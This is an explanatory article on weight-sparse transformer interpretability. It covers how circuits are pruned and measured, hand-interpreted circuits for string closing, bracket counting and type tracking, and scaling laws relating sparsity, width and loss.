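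The choice of ablation can change the size of a circuit considerably. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori's replication with small models trained on simple stories, found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. Drori used zero ablation for the rest of the project, but later suspected that mean ablation would have represented the model more accurately, even though it needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she". *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaced ablated components with constants chosen to minimise the loss, and got smaller circuits with lower loss. Circuit sizes from studies that use different ablation methods are therefore not comparable.

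### How the pruning algorithm works

A model with 8 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 180,000 nodes if its attention heads together are as wide as the residual stream. There are too many combinations of nodes to try them all, so Gao and colleagues use gradient descent to learn which nodes to keep.

Each node gets one mask parameter, τ, between −1 and 1. If τ is above zero, the node is on for every prompt and token; otherwise it is off for all of them. The parameters start close to 0.1, so nearly every node is on at first.

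**A substitute gradient.** Lowering τ from 0.10 to 0.09 leaves the node on, so the true gradient is zero, the same problem as with a penalty on L0. Gao and colleagues keep the on-off step when the model makes its predictions, but replace its slope with that of a smooth S-shaped curve when they compute gradients:

forward pass: m = 1 if τ > 0, otherwise m = 0

backward pass: dm/dτ ≈ s(1 − s)/T, where s = sigmoid(τ/T)

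The temperature T sets how wide the curve is. At the initial value of 1, the slope is 0.25 at τ = 0 and about 0.20 at τ = −1, so a node that is off keeps receiving a gradient and can turn back on. This gradient is biased because it comes from a curve that the model doesn't use, but it still indicates roughly whether a node helps with the task.

**A price for each node.** The algorithm minimises:

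task loss + c · k

where k is the number of nodes that are on and c is the price per node. The price starts at 0.0001, so a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than that, and 1,000 nodes add 0.1 to the total. Each training step uses 64 pairs of prompts.

**Bisection to the target.** This training ends at some compromise between loss and size, and the loss is unlikely to be exactly the target of 0.15. The researchers then use bisection to find the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches the target. Bisection repeatedly tests the midpoint between a number that is too small and one that is large enough. Ten tests are enough to narrow 1,000 candidates down to one. The result sometimes differs a lot from the number of nodes at the end of training.

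A pruned circuit often gives the right completion a higher score (logit) than the wrong one, but by the wrong margin. If the margin is 0.5, the right completion gets a probability of 62 percent and the loss is 0.47. Multiplying the scores by four widens the margin to 2, which raises the probability to 88 percent and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit now meets the target without any extra nodes. Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the scores for each circuit, though they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

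The result of pruning depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, the temperature and the penalty per node. An automatic search method called CARBS therefore tunes these settings separately for each combination of model and task. Each search runs the pruning 256 times, in 32 rounds of 8, so one model needs 5,120 runs to cover all 20 tasks. The circuits are generally poor in the first rounds and much better in the later ones. Tuning separately makes comparisons between models fairer, because a single group of settings might suit sparse models better than dense ones.

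The result is the smallest circuit that the algorithm found, and the model may contain a smaller one. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its own circuit comparisons. The search is also somewhat random. When *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) used learned masks on an image model with 74,160 nodes, two identical runs gave different results for about 3 percent of the nodes.

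### Learned masks against attribution

Researchers can also choose nodes by attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much the task loss would change if a node were removed. They keep the nodes with the highest estimates. Attribution takes far less computation than learning a mask, and Yan and colleagues use a version of it to rank their units. However, Gao and colleagues found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution did at every target loss they tried.

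One weakness of attribution is that it scores each node without considering which others will stay. If two nodes carry the same information, they may get similar scores, so attribution tends to keep both or drop both. A learned mask can keep one and drop the other, because the penalty for each node kept discourages keeping both. Gao and colleagues also tried pruning with the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, described in the previous section, but could not beat their own method.

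Because the better search optimises only for low loss and few nodes, it can also find circuits that the full model does not use.

### From nodes to edges

The algorithm penalizes nodes, but the reported score is the number of edges. A circuit in which a single neuron reads from one channel and writes to another has three nodes and two edges. In larger circuits, the number of edges depends on how densely the remaining nodes are connected.

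Suppose a circuit has ten channels to read from, ten neurons and ten channels to write to. In a dense model, every neuron connects to all 20 channels, which makes 200 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model reads from only two channels and writes to only two, there are 40 edges. Both circuits have 30 nodes, but the dense one scores five times worse because the score counts edges.

The measure is partly meant to capture this difference, because anyone following the computation has to deal with the extra connections. But many of the 200 edges may have almost no effect, and an algorithm that removes whole nodes can't delete them individually. Some of the gap between sparse and dense models may therefore come from the pruning method. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be ideal, but that they pruned nodes because this was computationally simpler.

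The score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across tasks, which stops a few large circuits from dominating it. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the ordinary average is 370 and the geometric mean is 100. With 20 tasks, shrinking any one circuit to a tenth of its size lowers the score by about 11 percent, whatever its original size.

### Circuits 16 times smaller

In the comparison behind the 16-fold difference, Gao and colleagues matched the sparse and the dense model by pretraining loss. Otherwise, the sparse model might have had smaller circuits simply because it had learned less. Similarly, when Yan and colleagues compared methods for replacing parts of a model, they compared circuits only if the models' losses before pruning differed by at most 0.001.

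Gao and colleagues then pruned both models to a range of target losses, from around 0.5, which corresponds to a 61 percent probability on the right answer, down to around 0.002, or 99.8 percent. Circuits needed more edges to meet stricter targets. The sparse model's advantage was about the same at each loss, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.15 as the target.

The exact factor is less certain than the direction because it comes from one pair of models and may include some of the effect of counting edges after pruning nodes. Drori's replication measured circuits by their number of nodes instead, and compared three sparse models with a dense one on three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits at a given loss. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction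 was smaller. Counting edges therefore can't explain the whole advantage of sparse models, although the advantage seems to vary between tasks. Drori's models also had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 million to 1.4 million, so the replication is weak evidence of how large the factor should be.

Smaller circuits can still have many edges. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparse models of different sizes, the average circuit size ranged from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. Their best-known example, the circuit that closes strings, has only 9 edges after they removed some unnecessary nodes by hand.

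### What the score leaves out

Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. It does not measure whether the nodes represent anything a person would recognise. A circuit of 50 edges gets the same score whether each node represents one clear concept or responds to several unrelated things. The researchers found that some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in the more complex tasks. To find out what nodes meant, they had to study circuits by hand, which took about a day each.

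The score also doesn't measure how much there is to explain about each node. Someone may know that a node is active inside lists without knowing why its activation is 0.2 in one place and 0.6 in another. To see how much these differences matter, Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two values, one low and one high, and measured the task loss again. The loss, which was 0.15 for every model after pruning, rose to an average of between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model, so the circuits had been using finer differences in magnitude.

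The two measures of interpretability conflict here. With the total parameter count fixed, a lower L0 gives smaller circuits, but models with a higher L0 generally tolerated two-valued nodes better. The results were noisy, and a node that needs more than two values can still be understandable. One node in the bracket task has three levels, for being outside a list, inside a list, or inside a nested list, and all three are easy to understand. Still, sparser weights do not seem to improve every aspect of interpretability.

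Finally, the score covers only 20 simple behaviours that the researchers thought of in advance. It doesn't measure how readable the model is on other tasks, and a weight with a clear role in one task may do something different in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* makes this objection to circuits in general, since each one describes what some weights do for one task on one kind of input. A model could therefore have very small circuits on all 20 tasks while most of its weights remain unexplained. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models' computation are still uninterpreted.

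## What do the extracted circuits look like?

Gao and colleagues manually interpreted the circuits for three tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, closing a list with the right number of brackets, and recalling whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers started with the pruned circuit, removed nodes that barely affected the loss, and described what each remaining node seemed to represent. They checked these descriptions by changing individual activations by hand and watching the effect. They picked these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, so the examples are closer to the best case than to a typical one.

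The three circuits come from two models. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, lists a model with 118 million total parameters for the string circuit, the cleanest of the three, and one with 475 million for the other two. The smaller model is older, and OpenAI trained it with a somewhat different recipe from the one described earlier, using several values of L0 at the same time.

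### Closing a string

In one task, the model receives code such as `print("hello` and has to predict `")` or `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two neurons in the first layer (layer 0) and one attention head in layer 10.

**Detecting the quotation mark.** The token `("` enters the residual stream through channel 207, and `('` enters through channel 205. Neuron 863 reads channel 207, and neuron 2790 reads channel 205. Both neurons push channel 985 up, which makes it a quote detector that is positive wherever a string opens. They push channel 460 in opposite directions, up for a double quote and down for a single one, which makes it a quote-type classifier.

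Head 82 in layer 10 copies the quote type to the last token. It uses the quote detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the match between query and key is strong at the opening quotation mark and weak everywhere else. Suppose the match is 6 at the quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The quotation mark then gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95 percent, of the attention. If the value is +1 at a double quote, −1 at a single quote and 0 at the other tokens, the head's weighted average is +0.95 or −0.95. The head writes this result to channel 83, which raises the score of the matching closing token.

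| | String opened with `("` | String opened with `('` |
|---|---|---|
| Active neuron in layer 0 | 863 | 2790 |
| Channel 985 (quote detector) | positive | positive |
| Channel 460 (quote type) | positive | negative |
| Where the last token attends | the opening quote | the opening quote |
| Channel 83 at the last token | positive | negative |
| Prediction | `")` | `')` |

The key must be the same for both kinds of quotation mark, but the value must differ. The nine edges are two into the neurons, four out of them, one into the key, one into the value, and one from the value to channel 83. The query has no incoming edge because it is constant.

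Gao and colleagues tested that last simplification on the whole pretraining distribution. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised it by 0.000147, so a constant preserves about 82 percent of what the query contributes. The query does seem to vary usefully on some text, but the researchers are confident that the mechanism is right for this task's prompts.

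### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. The circuit uses two attention heads to turn a count into a yes-or-no decision.

The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels (759, 826 and 1711). Head 125 in layer 2 adds the three together in a single value channel, which is active at every opening bracket. This head has a query close to zero and the same key at every token, so all tokens match equally well and get equal shares of the attention. The head therefore just averages its value over the context. If the value is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the head writes this to residual channel 1249:

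average = opening brackets so far / tokens so far

Gao and colleagues call this channel the nesting depth, but it more exactly measures how common opening brackets are in the context. Their account of it does not involve closing brackets.

Head 80 in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query. This model has attention sinks, which let a head stay idle. Suppose every one of n tokens has the same match s with the query, and the sink has the value b. The share of attention that goes to tokens instead of the sink is:

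share = n · eˢ / (eᵇ + n · eˢ)

Because of the exponentials, this share rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a small range of s. The average is low in a flat list, so s stays below the sink and the head does almost nothing. A nested list raises the average enough to push s above the sink, and the head then writes a positive value to channel 1079, which raises the score of `]]`.

### Predicting where the model fails

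An average is a poor measure of depth, and the formula above suggests two ways to make it misleading. One is to add an opening bracket unrelated to the list, for example in a comment on an earlier line. The other is to make a nested list so long that its brackets become a small fraction of the context.

Here is an example with invented numbers, where s is 200 times the average and b is 18:

| Context | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Share not going to the sink | Prediction |
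|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1% | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 99% | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 25 | 2 | 0.08 | 77% | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 1% | `]`, wrong |

The long nested list has the same average as the short flat one, so head 80 has almost nothing to tell them apart.

The real model failed in both ways. When Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list of five numbers, the model predicted `]]`. They also gave the unpruned model nested lists of increasing length, up to about 70 elements. The activation of channel 1249 shrank roughly in inverse proportion to context length, the probability of the correct `]]` fell with it, and on longer lists the model predicted `]`.

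These attacks support the explanation better than the circuit's low task loss does, because pruning does not reward a circuit for predicting the full model's mistakes on other inputs. The evidence is weaker for the comment attack than for dilution, because the researchers show an example but give no failure rate.

A later version of the paper adds that dilution also works on dense models of similar capability. If so, studying a sparse model can reveal a weakness in an ordinary one, which is much of what the researchers hope to use sparse models for. This doesn't show that the dense models also average over brackets. Small models might do badly on long nested lists for another reason, such as having seen few of them in training. To settle this, someone would have to find the averaging step in a dense model.

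### What the bracket diagram leaves out

The published diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. To make it that small, Gao and colleagues removed some parts of the model that matter for the task and scaled up others to compensate.

One of these parts is in layer 3, which also writes to channel 1249. One head there repeats layer 2's computation and another copies layer 2's result, so together they amplify the signal. The other part is the final MLP, in layer 7, which processes channel 1079 before the model makes its prediction. Removing either part hurts performance on the task, but multiplying the remaining signal by a constant recovers most of the lost performance.

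Rescaling of this kind can hide superposition. If layer 3 also wrote separate information to channel 1249, the simplified circuit would conceal it. To test for this, the researchers replaced what layer 3 writes to the channel with a scaled copy of what layer 2 writes, and measured the pretraining loss. It rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed layer 3's contribution entirely. In a similar test on the final MLP, the loss rose by 0.000058 with the replacement and 0.000269 with removal. In both cases the linear replacement recovers roughly 80 percent of the contribution. That supports calling these parts redundant, but leaves about a fifth of their contribution across the pretraining data unexplained.

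### Tracking a variable's type

The third task is harder. An early line of code is either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. Several lines later, `current` appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add` if it is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

A single copying step is not enough if the model finds the type by looking up the variable's name. At the later use, the last token is `current`, which identifies the variable but not its type. The type is at the `set()` token, which starts out with no information about the variable's name. So the model first has to attach the name to the type:

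1. A head in layer 4 (head 73) attends mostly to recent tokens. At the `set()` token it picks up the embedding of `current`, which came just before, and adds it to the residual stream. The `set()` token now carries both the type and the name.
2. A head in layer 6 (head 26) uses the name as both query and key. At the later `current`, the query matches the key at the `set()` token, and the head copies the type from there to the last token.

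If the early line has an empty string instead, the same two steps copy the string type and the model predicts `+=`. The first head uses one query-key channel and one value channel, and the second uses three query-key channels and two value channels.

Gao and colleagues call their diagram of this circuit a rough schematic, and make weaker claims about it than about the other two. They know which heads move the information and in what order, but they have not separated the computation into nodes that each represent one thing. OpenAI describes the explanation as partial but still useful for predicting what the model does, though the researchers report no test comparable to the bracket attacks. They also studied only a version of the task where the variable is always called `current`, so it is unclear whether the model would use the same channels for other names.

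### Reading a circuit without a task

The researchers found all three circuits by starting from a task. Ideally, a person could label the nodes of a sparse model once and then follow the edges to find its circuits, including those for behaviours nobody had thought to test.

How hard this would be depends partly on how many other edges the circuit's components have. Someone without task prompts doesn't know which edges belong together and has to consider them all. Gao and colleagues therefore counted every edge that connects each circuit's main components to the rest of the network:

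| Circuit | Components counted | All their edges | Edges in the published circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | 4, simplified |
| Counting brackets, parts left out | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 | none |
| Tracking a type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | no count given |

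More than a fifth of the string circuit's 41 edges are part of the explanation. A person could look at all 41, and the researchers are optimistic that someone could work out the circuit from the weights alone.

They think this would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit. Its six channels have about 47 edges each, compared with about 10 for each component of the string circuit, and the total is 1,500 edges with the parts left out of the diagram. Someone starting from the weights would also have no reason to leave those parts out, because the researchers recognised them as redundant only by measuring the effect of removing or replacing them.

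The type-tracking circuit has only about 14 edges per component, yet the researchers expect that it may also be hard to read without task data. Having few edges doesn't make a circuit readable if the nodes they connect have no clear meaning. For example, a person can understand an edge from a "quote detector" to an attention key but learns very little from an edge between two unlabelled mixtures.

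### Do nodes keep one meaning?

A node label based on 20 tasks is useful for understanding the rest of the model only if it also fits the node's behavior outside those tasks. Researchers call a node monosemantic if it has the same meaning in every context.

Gao and colleagues examined nodes from the string circuit on the full pretraining distribution and found that some, but not all, were monosemantic. Their published example is the value that head 82's layer writes to channel 83. Across ordinary code, this value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero outside strings. They checked documents from several levels of activation, so this description covers the node's usual behaviour as well as its peaks. However, they say that they cherry-picked this node and that others are less clean.

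*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* independently found the same behavior in the two neurons at the start of this circuit. On general Python code, neuron 863 was active on double quotes and neuron 2790 on single quotes.

Evidence about typical nodes is weaker. Gao and colleagues published activations for a few randomly selected residual-stream nodes, excluding dead ones, and judged the nodes "somewhat interpretable". They give no score and no comparison with random nodes from a dense model. They also note that small models trained on Python are unlikely to represent very complex concepts, which should make any node easier to label.

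A node can also have one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) reported this in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, which introduced a public viewer for the sparse model on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models. They therefore have a language model label positive and negative activations separately. In their example, one neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword `for`, and its strongest negative ones are on the built-in function `sorted`.

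Positive and negative values can represent a single concept. In the string circuit, the sign shows which kind of quotation mark opened the string. But `for` and `sorted` aren't obviously opposites, so that neuron looks more like the smallest case of superposition described earlier, in which two concepts share a channel by taking opposite signs.

The labels also depend on how people produce them. Existing labelling tools gave Lin and colleagues descriptions such as "snippets of code", which would fit almost any node in a model trained only on Python. They had to write a tool for Python, which gives narrower labels such as "for loop and its iterable". They also had to simplify their sample code, because many of the words in ordinary comments and strings were missing from the model's training data, and the strongest activations on such text made no sense. They warn that the work is not yet fully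 validated.

Some nodes have a clear role that can't be described by naming a concept that activates them. Gao and colleagues mention attention keys whose activation grows steadily through the context, which makes a head favour recent tokens. Such a node is active almost everywhere, but its effect on attention is easy to explain.

A node's label also has to be based on the node's behavior in the full model if it is meant to describe that model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori found readable circuits in models trained on English stories, but some of their nodes changed meaning when pruning removed the rest of the network.

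## What do the number of nonzero weights and the total parameter count each change?

The circuits in the previous section came from only two models, too few to show much about how a model's settings affect its circuits. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a grid of sparse models and measured the pretraining loss and average circuit size of each. Lowering L0, the number of nonzero weights, made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Raising the total parameter count while keeping L0 fixed made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss.

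### The two sweeps

The grid has five values of L0: 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 and 14.8 million. The total parameter count runs from about ten million to about a billion. Gao and colleagues varied it by changing the models' width while keeping the number of layers fixed. Most parameters are in the attention and MLP matrices, whose size grows with the square of the width, so a hundredfold range in total parameters requires only a tenfold range in width. With 8 layers, that is roughly 320 to 3,200 residual channels.

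The losses range from about 0.9 to 1.3. A model with a loss of 0.9 typically gives the right token a probability of about 41 percent, and a model with a loss of 1.3 gives it about 27 percent.

The researchers varied one quantity at a time and plotted loss against circuit size. Reducing the number of nonzero weights (L0) moves models along the capability-interpretability frontier, making circuits smaller but raising loss. Increasing the total parameter count shifts the whole frontier, and wider models dominate narrower ones with the same L0. Increasing activation sparsity helps at first and then hurts. In a separate fit of loss alone, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that MLP width mattered more than activation sparsity.

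These results make it risky to describe a model only by its percentage of zeros. Suppose a model has 10 million nonzero weights out of 100 million. There are two ways to get from 90 percent zeros to 99 percent, and they have opposite effects on the loss:

| Model | Nonzero weights | Total parameters | Zeros | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 100 million | 90% | | |
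| Lower L0 | 1 million | 100 million | 99% | higher | smaller |
| Greater width | 10 million | 1 billion | 99% | lower | smaller |

Lowering L0 shrinks circuits partly because circuit size is measured in edges, and a model with fewer nonzero weights has fewer edges to count. If L0 fell to a sixteenth and a circuit kept the same nodes, the circuit would keep about a sixteenth of its edges. Across the grid, L0 varies sixteenfold but circuit sizes vary only about eightfold, from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, and some of that variation comes from the total parameter count. Circuits therefore shrink proportionally less than L0 does, so each task apparently takes up a larger share of a sparser model. One plausible reason is that a model with few connections per neuron needs more neurons to do the same job.

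### More places for the same weights

A model gets worse when it loses nonzero weights. Adding zeros makes it better, even though a zero does no computing, because training has more positions in which to place the nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues describe the wider model as strictly more expressive. It could copy the narrower model by leaving its extra neurons and channels unconnected, although the rule meant to keep at least four nonzero weights on every neuron interferes with this slightly. It can also do things the narrower model can't, such as represent two concepts in separate channels instead of a shared one.

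The choice of positions is also information that the model has learned. If a matrix has four positions and exactly one nonzero weight, there are four possible patterns, so the pattern carries 2 bits in addition to the weight's value. With sixteen positions it carries 4 bits. In general, the number of patterns is the number of ways to choose L0 positions out of N, where N is the total parameter count. The base-2 logarithm of that number is approximately:

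L0 · log₂(eN / L0) bits

Here e is about 2.718. For a model with one million nonzero weights, the formula gives:

| Total parameters | Bits per nonzero weight | Bits in the whole pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.8 | 4.8 million |
| 100 million | 8.1 | 8.1 million |
| 1 billion | 11.4 | 11.4 million |

Doubling the width quadruples the total parameter count N, which adds 2 bits per nonzero weight whatever the starting width. But the wider the model already is, the more new positions this requires. Going from 10 to 40 million total parameters adds 30 million positions, while going from 250 million to a billion adds 750 million.

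These figures are upper limits. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the pattern but not the computation, so some patterns are duplicates. In a model of width 2,048 with a million nonzero weights, these duplicates account for less than a tenth of the bits. Training probably lowers the figures more, because it has to find a good pattern among an enormous number of bad ones. Gao and colleagues believe their method does not search the possible patterns as efficiently as it could.

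The counting argument explains the lower loss, but the circuits are probably smaller mainly because each neuron has fewer connections. In the one-matrix example from the first section, doubling the width at the same L0 cut each neuron's connections from about 20 to about 10 and made a direct link between any two neurons much less likely. A circuit with a given number of neurons therefore tends to have fewer edges, and unrelated neurons are less likely to interfere with it.

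Widening a model at a fixed L0 eventually stops helping. If an 8-layer model spread 0.9 million nonzero weights over a billion positions, each neuron would have about three inputs and three outputs. In a much wider model, many neurons would have no connections and so would add nothing.

### Independent evidence on loss

The sweeps come from one research group, one kind of data and one training recipe. Other researchers have provided independent evidence about capability by fitting scaling laws for weight sparsity. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. The three studies below measured model performance but not circuit size, so they can't confirm or refute the interpretability result.

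Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues published the first such law in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023). For the language part of the study, they trained 48 models to fill in missing pieces of web text. The models had 1.3 million to 85 million nonzero weights, which covers most of the OpenAI grid. In each model, 0, 50, 75 or 87.5 percent of the weights were zero. Each sparse model started dense, and the researchers gradually set its smallest weights to zero between 25 and 75 percent of the way through training.

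When the researchers compared models with the same number of nonzero weights, the sparser ones had a lower loss, but each further step helped less. If S is the share of zeros, the part of the loss that depends on the model is:

(16.8 · (1 − S)^0.722 + 45) / L0^0.245

The rest is a term that depends only on the amount of data, plus a constant. As S rises, the first term in the numerator shrinks towards zero but the 45 remains, so the benefit of extra zeros has a limit.

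The benefit can be expressed as the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. At 50 percent zeros, a sparse model performed like a dense one with 1.59 times as many nonzero weights. The factor was 2.16 at 75 percent zeros and 2.63 at 87.5 percent. Extending the formula to a model that is almost entirely zeros gives a ceiling of about 3.65. Frantar and colleagues found nearly the same factors for image models, and they note that earlier pruning experiments on the language model Gopher reached a factor of 2.5 at 90 percent zeros.

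They also think the pattern of zeros can encode extra information, which is the idea behind the counting argument. But training evidently can't use all of this extra capacity. The number of bits the pattern can encode grows without limit as a model gets wider, whereas their fitted benefit levels off. Some of their runs even got slightly worse when the total parameter count was 64 times the number of nonzero weights, which they attribute to imperfect pruning and optimization.

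### Does the benefit come from starting dense?

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, give a different explanation for why sparse models do well for their size. They trained models with 58, 162 and 468 million parameters and pruned them during training to between 20 and 80 percent zeros. The final loss followed the average number of remaining parameters over the course of training:

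loss = A / N̄^α + B / D^β + E

N̄ is that average, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. For dense models, N̄ is the number of parameters, and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law. The formula's predictions were off by 0.016 on average. The models with 80 percent zeros averaged about twice as many parameters during training as they had at the end, and they performed like dense models twice their final size.

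If this is right, extra total parameters help because the model is larger while it learns. The same could apply to the OpenAI sweep, since those models also start dense. A wider model has more nonzero weights than a narrow one through most of the first half of training, even if both end with the same L0.

But the rule can't explain the whole sweep. If a model has 400 million total parameters and its L0 falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, it averages about 111 million nonzero weights across the full run for a target of 14.8 million, and about 101 million for a target of 0.9 million. The rule therefore predicts almost the same loss for both targets, yet Gao and colleagues found that lowering L0 at a fixed total parameter count reduces capability.

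The rule is inaccurate even at lower sparsity. For the pruning schedule that Frantar and colleagues used, it predicts factors of about 1.4, 2.1 and 3.6, but they measured 1.6, 2.2 and 2.6. Its predictions are roughly right up to 75 percent zeros and too high beyond that. Jin and colleagues tested it only up to 80 percent.

*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test by removing the dense phase. Its models have the same number of nonzero weights throughout training. At regular intervals, the training procedure removes the smallest weights and adds the same number of connections at random positions. If a larger total parameter count still lowers the loss in this setup, the reason can't be that the model started with more nonzero weights.

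The study has 500 training runs on web text, with 15 to 960 million nonzero weights and up to 93.75 percent zeros. For models that see each token once, Wu and colleagues fitted:

loss = A · ((1 − S)^ε + P · S^μ) / L0^α + B / D^β + E

The fitted values are ε = −0.0097, P = −0.273, μ = 0.847 and α = 0.327. The expression in the large brackets equals 1 for a dense model, and a value below 1 means that zeros help. At 50 percent zeros, for example, it is 1.007 − 0.273 × 0.556, or about 0.855.

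The next table converts this factor to an equivalent dense size so that it can be compared with the older law. Asterisks mark extrapolations beyond the sparsity used to fit the formula.

| Zeros | Total parameters per nonzero weight | Factor, Wu and colleagues | Equivalent dense size, Wu and colleagues | Equivalent dense size, Frantar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.855 | 1.6 × L0 | 1.6 × L0 |
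| 75% | 4 | 0.800 | 2.0 × L0 | 2.2 × L0 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 0.777 | 2.2 × L0 | 2.6 × L0 |
| 93.75% | 16 | 0.769 | 2.2 × L0 | 3.0 × L0* |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.796* | 2.0 × L0* | 3.6 × L0* |

The two laws agree closely at 50 percent zeros, so extra weight positions help at a fixed number of nonzero weights, even without a dense start. At higher sparsity, the older law is more favourable. Starting dense may be part of the reason, but it is hard to tell because the two studies also used different model designs and training methods. Both trained language models on the same collection of web text.

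### The role of limited data

The factor from Wu and colleagues is lowest at about 96 percent zeros and then starts to rise. They attribute the rise to a shortage of data. At the same L0, more zeros mean more total parameters, and a model can learn only so much from a fixed amount of text about which positions to use. Their models with the least text relative to their size had fewer than two tokens of distinct text per position.

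In the smallest models, which had the most data relative to their size, the loss kept falling up to the highest sparsity tested. This fits the explanation but not the formula, in which the best share of zeros is the same for every model size and amount of data. The formula's minimum loss also lies just outside the tested range. The estimated rise at 99.9 percent sparsity depends on the tiny exponent ε, so the rise is weak evidence that very sparse models get worse.

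It is weaker still for OpenAI's models. One pass through the full 35 billion tokens of Python would give a model with a billion total parameters 35 tokens per position, and the smaller models more. If scarce data causes the turn, the turn should come later for these models or not at all. The largest L0 in the OpenAI grid is also about the same as the smallest in this study, so the comparison requires extrapolating in both size and sparsity.

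The same study finds a different optimum, about 45 to 50 percent zeros, when the amount of distinct text is fixed but the researcher can choose any model size and repeat the text as many times as helps. Repeated text is less useful than new text, but its value falls more slowly with moderate sparsity. According to the fitted law, 16 passes through the same text help a dense model about as much as 5.3 passes' worth of new text, and help a model with 50 percent zeros about as much as 7.1. At very high sparsity, the fitted benefit of making the model larger runs out sooner, so the optimum is at moderate sparsity. The limit on text matters less for the OpenAI work, where language models generate the training data and can produce more of it.

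### Removing weights costs more than adding zeros gains

The scaling laws also give a sense of proportion that the direction of the two sweeps does not. Take a model with 50 percent zeros and move it to 87.5 percent, which is within the range that both laws cover. One way is to quadruple the total at the same L0. The other is to keep the total and cut L0 to a quarter. The table shows what happens to the part of the loss that depends on the model:

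| Change | Frantar and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the total, same L0 | 12% lower | 9% lower |
| Same total, a quarter of the L0 | 24% higher | 43% higher |

Both laws match Gao and colleagues on the direction of each effect, but they also suggest that width can make up for only a limited loss of nonzero weights. If the ceiling of 3.65 holds, enough extra width could make up for a dense model losing two thirds of its nonzero weights, but not three quarters.

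The sparsest OpenAI models are beyond the range of all three studies, and the laws extrapolated to them predict little further benefit from width. As the share of zeros rises from 93.75 to 99.9 percent, the equivalent dense size rises from 3.0 to 3.6 times the number of nonzero weights (L0) under one law and falls from 2.2 to 2.0 times under the other. The evidence that loss improves at these densities therefore comes mainly from Gao and colleagues' own sweep. Their training method may explain some of the difference between their results and the laws' predictions, since their models start dense and every zeroed weight keeps receiving gradients.

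### Training on more tokens

Training the same model for longer also lowers the loss, but Gao and colleagues found that it generally makes the circuits larger. At the amounts of data they used, training on more tokens did not improve the frontier, so longer training is more like raising L0 than increasing width.

They don't explain why. A model with a fixed number of weights may only be able to keep improving by using each weight for more purposes. Nodes that once served a single task would then take part in several, and a circuit would need extra nodes to cancel what the others add. If so, longer training would bring back some of the entanglement that sparse weights remove, but nobody has tested this.

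If loss is all that matters, however, longer training favors sparser models. Frantar and colleagues found that the best share of zeros for a given number of nonzero weights rises with training time, because dense models run out of room to improve sooner. That benefit is in loss, which doesn't measure interpretability. Circuit sizes are also hard to compare when one model has trained on much more data than the other.

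### Features that are simply on or off

At a fixed total parameter count, models with a higher L0 (more nonzero weights) have larger circuits, but those circuits generally work better than the circuits of lower-L0 models when each node can take only two values.

The procedure behind that result, which Gao and colleagues call binarization, replaces each node's activation x with:

ℓ if x is below (ℓ + r) / 2, and r otherwise

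ℓ is the low value and r is the high one. To choose their starting values, the researchers try three cut-offs for each node, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from its lowest to its highest observed activation. For each cut-off, they set ℓ to the average activation below it and r to the average above it. They keep the cut-off that reduces task performance least.

This changes very little for a node that is usually near 0 or near 1, but it forces two levels of the three-level node in the bracket task to merge.

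Training starts with the original activations and gradually turns each node's response into a step function, because switching every node to two values at once would be abrupt.

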